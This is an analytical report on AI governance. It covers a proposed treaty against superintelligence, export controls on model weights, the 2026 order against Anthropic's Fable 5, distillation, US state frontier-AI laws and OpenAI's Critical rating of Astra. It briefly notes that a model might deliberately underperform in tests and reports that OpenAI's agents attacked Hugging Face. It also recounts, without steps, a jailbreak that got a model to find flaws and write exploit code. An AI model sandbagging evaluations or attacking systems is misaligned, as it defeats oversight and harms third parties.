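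A related worry is that a government that tracks researchers, reads their code and controls large data centres could use the same powers against its critics. The mechanisms Scher lists include software that monitors employees' work devices and secure offices where personal devices are forbidden. He acknowledges that bad actors could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would give perhaps one to ten people unmatched power. They suggest narrow legal powers, oversight by several countries and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison assumes that superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. If it is not, the surveillance would certainly do harm and might bring no benefit.

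Officials would also have trouble deciding what the ban covers. Article VIII restricts work that would "significantly" increase capabilities "toward superintelligent performance", but researchers often cannot tell beforehand what their work will lead to. A method for training a medical model efficiently may work just as well for a general one. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish benign AI activities from dangerous ones. Under the draft, a research division of the technical body would set the boundary, answer researchers' questions and revise the rules. Scher adds that researchers could register their plans in advance to avoid breaking the law by accident. These measures would make the rules easier to follow, but they would give officials a great deal of discretion, and the United States and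 China could each veto the officials' decisions.

Even a competent official would find it hard to restrict improvements in training data. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may generate it, or the subjects it covers. Inspectors would then need to confirm which data a developer had used, and the methods for doing so are not ready.

Scher and colleagues consider secret data centres the hardest problem. They are not sure they could find one with 1,000 H100s, which could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 12 days and $10^{25}$ in four months. They propose combining several sources of information, including satellites, electricity use, chip sales records, informants and each country's own spies. A country could also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

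The draft's inspection rule has a serious flaw, because it would let either the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. Each inspection would need unanimous approval from the Executive Council, which at first consists of those two countries. A refusal would arouse suspicion, and the other country could still use its own intelligence, but neither would show what was in the building. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot refuse challenge inspections, though no such inspection has ever taken place.

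Countries could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. In a 2023 essay, Yudkowsky went further and asked nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. MIRI argues that governments that feared superintelligence might attack even without a treaty, and that shared rules and verification could make such attacks less likely. But if one of the two leading powers broke the agreement, an attack might be too dangerous for the other to threaten credibly.

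AI systems that do research could defeat much of the plan. Its interviews and prison sentences work on people, but anyone can copy a capable model, and a smaller one may run on consumer hardware. The draft relies on the judgement that the models of August 2025 could not substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. By June 2026, Scher had come to expect that AI systems would do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty took effect. A hidden project would then need chips but hardly any experts, and its small staff would be less likely to include an informant.

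Scher would deal with this mainly by preventing such models from being built. A treaty could limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score poorly on tests of AI research. For models that already exist, inspectors could check what users ask the models to do, or allow monitored chips to run only approved models. He points out that people would object less to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers. But these controls don't cover unmonitored chips, and no test can currently prove that a model lacks an ability. This objection has grown the most since MIRI published the draft, and the replies to it are the least developed.

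No government has shown that it wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist, but think it could appear if leaders understood the danger. They reject relying on better defences instead, because some attacks may be too cheap and too hard to stop. MIRI adds that many policies lacked support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly made them possible.

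MIRI proposes that the United States and China begin with small steps, promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and starting to track their own chips. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. After testing ways to verify limits together, they would negotiate the full treaty and invite other countries to join.

Arms control has often advanced in stages, so this path is more plausible than immediate agreement, but it takes time. If algorithmic progress was threefold a year, five or six H100s could do a year after MIRI published its draft what 16 could do at publication. If it was tenfold, two would be more than enough. Negotiators who took five years to reach the last stage could not simply adopt the draft's numbers. Even at threefold progress, a limit set to match what 16 H100s could do in 2025 would by then cover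 many home computers.

### Failures that governments could reverse

Delay does more damage in some areas than in others. Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could reverse each:

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Existing chips that nobody can track | Tampering with chip monitors |
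| New approaches to AI, or gains from longer inference | New chip production that nobody can track | Political influence of AI companies |
| Development of a catastrophically dangerous model | Training spread across many small sites | Refusal to accept international verification |
| Release of such a model | Failure of research restrictions | Weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Release of AI that can survive and spread without people | Society's dependence on AI | |
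| | Shifts in world politics, including war | |

Governments may be able to find hidden chips or wait for them to wear out, but everything in the first column concerns knowledge or models, which people can copy. A government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year. Political will may therefore return after a treaty is no longer technically feasible.

The ratings are judgements, and some depend on others, so a reversible political decision can have irreversible consequences. Barnett notes, for example, that refusing verification could lead to research restrictions failing or a dangerous model being developed.

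He advises governments to act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That uncertainty is real, but it would justify acting now at almost any date, so it does little to help governments decide how large a burden to accept. His recommendations are much less burdensome than a halt. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring technology, follow what new models can do, and exchange information with rivals. Small buyers could rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips that might later become hard to trace.

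None of these recommendations would restrict algorithm research, so the number of chips that a dangerous model needs would fall just as quickly.

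## Export controls on AI models

A government can restrict who may obtain or use a finished model, rather than restricting chips or research. The United States has tried this twice. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but it never enforced the requirement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but withdrew the order after 18 days.

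### The Diffusion Rule's control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule dealt mostly with chips, but it also created a category of controlled technology, numbered 4E091, for model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to anyone in any country if the model had taken at least $10^{26}$ operations to train. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said it chose to control weights rather than algorithms because model designs and supporting code are often public, and reverse-engineering them may be much easier than training new weights. Anyone who steals the weights can also copy them and send them anywhere immediately.

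A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Training a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP would take about 8,000 H100s a year. Someone who steals a trained model therefore skips training, the stage at which chip controls work best, and needs only enough hardware to run the model.

According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS would normally have approved licences to export weights to 18 allied countries and territories and refused them elsewhere. Companies based in the United States or those 18 places could still have stored weights in most other countries without a licence, if the facility met security standards. China and other places under American arms embargoes could not have received weights at all.

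BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign developers trained abroad on controlled chips. Almost every advanced chip is made using some American technology, so few closed models above the threshold would have fallen outside the rule. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce the rule or that foreign developers would learn of it.

This software control relied on hardware, since chips gave BIS its claim over foreign models and training compute determined which models the rule covered. BIS used compute as what it called a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, so the control had the same weakness as the EU's threshold. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the compute needed to match a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP would have fallen to about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, or $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ if it improved tenfold.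 A developer could then have exported an equally capable new model without a licence. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold over time, which would have exempted more such models.

The rule did not cover published weights, or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. Restricting a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a better one, so the second exemption would have automatically released more closed models from control as open-weight models improved. If BIS had judged power by training compute here too, closed models could have stayed controlled even after an open-weight model trained with less compute outperformed them. Developers could also have avoided the licence requirement by publishing their weights, which would have made them available to everyone the rule was meant to exclude.

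In May 2025 the Trump administration told officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) not to enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The control on model weights stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. The replacement rule covers chips and rented computing power but has no equivalent control on weights.

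### The letter about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

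Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model, even inside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

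On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

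Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from Commerce telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce regularly sends such letters to chip suppliers about specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

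The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two authorities in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had before used that regulation to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

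Commerce also had to treat online use of a model as an export, although the user receives only the model's answers. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew the licence requirement before the end of the month. Commerce's reasoning could cover any AI service with foreign users, not only Anthropic's.

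### What the government feared

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). He did not describe the specific problem. Anthropic says officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had jailbroken Fable 5 (bypassed its safeguards). The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

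*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter. The evidence for what led to the letter is weaker, since the accounts come mostly from Anthropic, anonymous sources and commentators. One of these accounts is in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a discussion with the former White House official Chris McGuire.

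| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Commerce required a licence for all foreign access | Anthropic's statement and a copy of the letter that Reuters saw |
| An Amazon report on a jailbreak prompted the order | Anthropic's account |
| Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the administration | Unconfirmed account repeated by ChinaTalk |
| The government had approved Fable 5's release | One person close to Anthropic, speaking to Reuters |
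| Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily | Politico, cited by Bove |
| Commerce singled out Anthropic because of an earlier dispute | Speculation reported by Just Security |

The earlier dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation, but none of these sources gives direct evidence that it motivated the order.

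Anthropic disputed the danger too. It tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order withheld only what a Chinese intelligence service could already get from a Chinese company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

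These tests do not fully resolve the government's concern. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the result, and the tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had extracted. Officials may have worried that a better jailbreak would expose the rest of the model's abilities. Anthropic says no one had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, but concedes that someone probably will. That makes the concern reasonable, although a narrow jailbreak was weak evidence of immediate danger.

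### Terms of the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

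Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued existing work. The letter that Cybersecurity News quotes only ends the licence requirement, so it is unclear how far the government could enforce the promises, other than by reimposing the requirement in another letter.

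Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks would be rated by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. Under the first criterion, a jailbreak scores low if weaker public models provide the same ability. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed models below the best open-weight one followed similar reasoning.

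### Reach and limits of model controls

Controls on models can stop uses that chip controls cannot. A foreign intelligence service can use an American model over the internet without owning any advanced chips, but the developer can cut it off within hours. More efficient training does not help the service regain access, because Lutnick's order named two models and did not depend on how much compute was used to train them.

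Better algorithms weaken such an order by helping other developers build equivalent models. Chinese models trail American ones by three to nine months on most estimates, so withholding an American model from Chinese users delays their access to an equivalent by at most about that long, and by less if other American companies offer one sooner. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of its equivalent model, users elsewhere can run it too, and no government can recall the copies. McGuire expected other countries to reach Fable 5's level very soon. He also said it was inconsistent to bar Canadians from an American model while letting China buy the chips used to make such models.

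The order also did a lot of damage relative to the protection it offered. Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 for hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had nothing to do with foreign intelligence. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair their own software flaws lost access to it for two weeks. Verifying users' identities in advance would allow a narrower order, though people could still evade it by borrowing accounts or working through intermediaries.

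Controls of this kind work only while the developer has the only copies of the weights. A licence requirement stops a company from sending weights to the wrong customer, but it does not prevent theft. The Diffusion Rule's security standards for sites that store weights abroad may therefore have been more useful than its licence requirement. BIS accepted that developers might need such sites to serve foreign customers well, but each extra site gives thieves another target. If each of 20 sites had an independent 1 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 per cent.

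### Distillation

A competitor can gain much of a model's ability by distilling it, without stealing its weights. The competitor sends the model many questions, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the work of writing good examples and finding out which ones help.

Suppose that a developer collects a million answers of 5,000 tokens each and trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on them once. With the usual formula of six operations per parameter and token, the training takes

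$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times (5 \times 10^{9}) = 9 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

which is less than a month's work for one H100. At an assumed price of 10 dollars per million tokens, the answers cost 50,000 dollars. Neither figure includes the large pre-training run that produced the developer's own model. Distillation therefore does not remove the need for chips, but it makes the last stages of development much cheaper.

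The Diffusion Rule would not have prevented this, because BIS deliberately left access to models over the internet unrestricted. An order like the one to Anthropic could prohibit it, but companies would still have to identify the offenders. If the developer in the example spread its million questions over 1,000 accounts, each account would ask about 33 a day for a month, as many as a busy programmer could easily ask.

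The main public accusation in 2026 came from Kratsios at the White House, who claimed that Moonshot had distilled an American model to make Kimi K3. The claim remains untested. Moonshot replied by crediting the model's architecture, but that does not rule out distillation.

The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot that Reuters linked to American safeguards against distillation are better evidence that Chinese developers depend on American models, because safeguards would hardly delay a company that had no use for those models. But Reuters' sources are anonymous, and the delays don't show which models the companies used or whether they broke any terms of service. Part of the delay could also come from engineers losing tools they used for ordinary programming.

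A model calling itself Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because text written by those systems is common online and can enter training data by accident. Stronger evidence would include account records linking a large set of questions to a particular company, and signs that the company's model was trained on the answers. American developers hold the account records, but they compete with the companies they would be accusing.

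How much of China's progress comes from distillation is also uncertain. Distilled models made little difference to the estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which suggests that distillation is not the main reason capable models need less compute each year. This evidence is weak, however, because some distillation is undisclosed. Even if all the accusations are true, Chinese developers also needed their own research and a lot of computing power.

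### Keeping training methods secret

For a government that relies on limiting chips, the theft of training methods may be more serious than the theft of model weights, because anyone who obtains the methods needs fewer chips to train a model. The methods can also help a thief build a series of better models, while stolen weights provide only one, which competitors will eventually overtake.

The 60-fold gap in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between the best major developer and small developers gives an idea of how much. If secret methods explained the whole gap, and a small developer could put them to use immediately, the leak would save it

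$$\frac{\log 60}{\log g}$$

years of ordinary progress. That is 3.7 years if efficiency improves threefold a year and 1.8 years if it improves tenfold. The real saving would be smaller, because part of the gap comes from better data, staff skill and errors in the estimates, and because some methods work only at large scale. A Chinese company with a large cluster could benefit fully from those methods too.

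This is a good reason to protect unpublished methods from theft. AI companies already keep many of them secret for commercial reasons, so better computer security and tighter access to research code would take little away from outside researchers. Requiring companies to keep new findings secret would do much more harm, because small developers and universities would lose methods they now learn from papers, and outside experts would have less chance to find mistakes or dangers in them.

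Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether chip rules are working. It has already left gaps in Barnett's study of discoveries and in Scher's estimates of catch-up progress. A government could reduce this problem by having companies report their methods and training compute confidentially, but independent researchers still could not check its conclusions.

Export law would be an especially blunt way to enforce secrecy. It treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so companies could need licences to share it with their own foreign researchers. McGuire recalls that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from this rule because of the harm to American business. Anthropic's foreign employees faced this problem in June 2026, when they lost access to their company's own models.

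American secrecy would also not stop the spread of methods that others discover and publish. Any developer can now use the techniques that DeepSeek published for V3.

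## Laws triggered by a developer's size or a model's measured abilities

Training methods and finished models can spread beyond a government's reach, but only a few companies build the leading models, and they are easy to identify. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that put safety duties on those companies. The duties depend on training compute and revenue, so more efficient training affects these laws too. Legislators could instead base duties on what a model can do in tests. OpenAI applied such a rule to itself in September 2026, when it classified its GPT-6 Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity.

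### Who the state laws cover

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, although she thought it imposed broad duties without enough detail. Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which, unlike the other two, requires yearly independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

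All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year, counting it and its affiliates together.

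Revenue therefore matters only once a company has passed the compute test:

| | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| No model above $10^{26}$ operations | No duties | No duties |
| At least one model above $10^{26}$ operations | Basic duties | Basic and additional duties |

*California SB 53* (2025), read here in AGORA's copy of the enacted text, sets out the basic duties. A frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon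 of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities and reduces catastrophic risks. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

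The laws differ mainly in timing and enforcement. The details for the other two states come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
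| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement of identity and ownership | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Highest fine for a main violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

Only large frontier developers face these fines. A smaller company that trains a model above $10^{26}$ operations must report a serious incident, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to do so.

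Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork of state laws, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, since leading developers operate in all three states. The second description is more accurate about who the laws cover, because their thresholds are identical. For the same reason, none of the three covers a model trained with just under $10^{26}$ operations.

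### How the definitions can change

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, to keep them aimed at frontier models and developers. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

New York's Department of Financial Services will recommend changes in a yearly report from 2028, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency's first report is due by January 2029. The New York department can also write rules to implement the RAISE Act and require more reporting, but the Act does not expressly let it change the compute or revenue figures. The European Commission, however, can amend the EU's threshold itself.

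Illinois will receive its first report two and a half years after the governor signed the law. Even at threefold algorithmic progress a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about 16-fold in that time. The reviews may not correct for this, because California's is meant to follow the frontier. As in Europe, that would probably mean raising the compute threshold and exempting older and smaller models.

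California's legislators acknowledged this gap in the findings at the start of SB 53. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

An early RAISE bill from the New York State Senate counted a company as a large developer if it had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute for all its frontier models. The bill also defined distillation, but the 2026 text contains neither the cost test nor the definition. None of the three laws mentions the compute that went into a teacher model, and neither do the EU's rules.

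### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should target large developers rather than particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than a billion dollars on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

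Their main example is o1-mini, which OpenAI released with its much larger reasoning model o1 in about September 2024. That month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took too little compute to fall under the bill, while a law based on OpenAI's spending would have covered it.

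Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed runs, the compute used to write synthetic data, or learning that continues after release. The question is harder when a large model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a small one. Legislators would have to decide whether the small model should have the same legal status as the large one. States could answer differently, and developers could arrange their training to stay below the threshold.

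Some dangers come from a company's conduct rather than from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that lets a rival build powerful models, or it might hire a saboteur. It might also run hundreds of small models together as one capable system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. A drug's risks, by contrast, rarely change once the manufacturer has shipped it.

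A law that covers the company can also avoid having to define what counts as a new model. A developer could report at regular intervals, rather than with each release, on any dangerous abilities it has found in the models it trains, stores or uses. It would also report before any decision likely to increase those abilities substantially.

The state laws adopt only part of this idea. Suppose a company with 5 billion dollars in revenue has already trained a model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and better methods then let it train a stronger model from scratch with $4 \times 10^{25}$. Under SB 53, the company is still a large frontier developer, but its framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the new model does not count as one. The company would not have to publish a report on the stronger model, and the law only encourages it to report safety incidents involving that model.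 California's whistleblower protections are broader, because they cover catastrophic risks from any of the company's general-purpose models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would close this gap for large companies. A legislature could do the same by amending the existing laws so that once a company meets the compute test, the duties apply to all its general-purpose models.

### Small and new companies

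A company might try to avoid a size test by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. The state laws deal with this by counting affiliates' revenue.

New companies are a bigger problem for a revenue test. A start-up could raise 3 billion dollars and train one of the world's best models before selling anything. Under the state laws, it would have only the basic duties, which carry no fines, and would not become a large frontier developer until the year after its revenue passed 500 million dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test is based on planned research spending, so it would cover the company from the start.

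Neither test covers a small company that catches up cheaply. At the chip rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP costs about 70 million dollars, well below the billion-dollar trigger. Raising the spending limit to keep pace with the frontier would widen this gap, while lowering it would cover the start-ups it is meant to exempt.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities could spread well beyond the largest firms, but write that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating everyone else. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favour large investments in making critical infrastructure more resilient, and argue that the biggest developers would still need oversight because their models would pose new or greater dangers. That is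 a good reason to regulate large companies, but it doesn't answer the objection that dangerous abilities could spread beyond them.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, regardless of who built it or how much compute they used. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has such triggers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) describes the framework's rating system for AI risks, in which "critical" is the highest level for cybersecurity.

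In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of Astra, then unreleased, showed large gains in programming and cybersecurity. Based on these tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It said that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

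The tests included public and private benchmarks, according to a secondary account, *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model develops working attacks. A perfect score does not show how far the model's abilities extend beyond the benchmark. A benchmark alone cannot establish that a model would succeed against real, defended systems, so the classification also depended on judgement.

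Under OpenAI's framework, the Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. The preliminary finding had already affected training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It cited both the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, so the pause cannot be attributed to the capability trigger alone. Despite the classification, OpenAI began releasing Astra within days, with limits on access to its cyber functions.

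OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose the tests and made the decision. It accepted delays and extra work as a result, which is some evidence that a developer will apply its own trigger even to its own disadvantage. But this is only one case, and a company with less money or a close competitor might act differently.

State law makes such frameworks partly enforceable. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must say which abilities it treats as potentially catastrophic and how it tests for them, and it can be fined for breaking its own rules. But the developer chooses those rules and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The highest fine is a million dollars per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it.

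The advocacy group ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. It says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Illinois's audits will check whether a company follows the law and its own framework, which could expose broken promises but would not strengthen a weak framework.

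An industry body with legal powers could set common thresholds instead. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering an organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Legislators would still have to define who counts as a frontier developer.

### Strengths and weaknesses of capability triggers

A capability trigger, unlike a compute threshold, does not become outdated as algorithms improve. If a developer built a model equal to Astra with a hundredth of the compute, it would still meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. But the tests need updating as defenders fix old flaws and models reach perfect scores.

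A law triggered by measured abilities applies late, because a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it. By then, a thief could steal the weights, or the company could already be using the model internally. Testing during training shortens the delay, as the early warning about Astra suggests, but a compute threshold can apply before training begins.

SB 53 requires California's reviewers to consider three things when weighing new definitions: whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability test is complicated to run, and developers can't be certain in advance whether its result will bring them under the law. But outsiders with access to a model can repeat the test, whereas they would need the developer's records to check the model's training compute.

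A test can also miss an ability. Suppose that a model fails a task in $n$ independent attempts. The highest success rate $p$ that is still consistent with this result at the 95 per cent level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that fails 100 times in testing might still succeed 3 per cent of the time. An attacker who made another 100 attempts would then have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers may also find better prompts or tools than the testers used, and a model might deliberately do badly in tests. OpenAI's August announcement treated doubt as a reason for caution. A law could do the same by applying whenever a developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability, but ruling one out would be expensive for a small company.

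Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers might avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding one brought new duties. They also think experts disagree too much about which abilities are dangerous, and how to measure them, for a whole regulatory system to depend on the answers. They still consider it reasonable to explore a carefully drafted trigger for clearly dangerous abilities. Cybersecurity abilities are probably among the easier ones to measure, since testers can check whether an attack works.

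### A capable model from a small company

Suppose a model first reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity with $10^{27}$ FLOP of training. Another developer could match it with $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP after about 2.3 years if algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, or after about 4.8 years if they become three times as efficient. Suppose a company with 20 million dollars in revenue and a research budget of 30 million dollars then trains such a model. Renting the chips would cost about 3.5 million dollars at 2024 prices.

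| Test | The company or its model | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, in all three state laws | $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | Above $10^{26}$ | Not covered |
| Revenue, in all three state laws | $20 million | Above $500 million | Not covered |
| Research spending, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | $30 million | Above $1 billion | Not covered |
| Capability, using OpenAI's definition | Can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided | Same ability | Covered, if someone tests it |

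The model is also below the EU's threshold, so the European Commission would have to notice and designate it. Only the capability criterion applies, and only if the company or an outsider runs the right tests. If the company has already published the weights, the law could be used only to punish the company afterwards.

Records of chip use could help a regulator decide which models to test. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, training this model would occupy about 1,700 chips for three months, and this use would appear in a cloud provider's billing records. A law could require a short safety test before release for every general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, including this one, and reserve the expensive duties for models that show dangerous abilities.

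The regulator would have to keep lowering that threshold, since with tenfold annual progress an equally capable model would need only $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP a year later. The definition of a dangerous ability could stay the same.

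## Restricted release to give defenders time

If tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can still choose who gets the model first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, only to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic expected other companies to build similar models soon, and wanted defenders to make the most urgent fixes before then.

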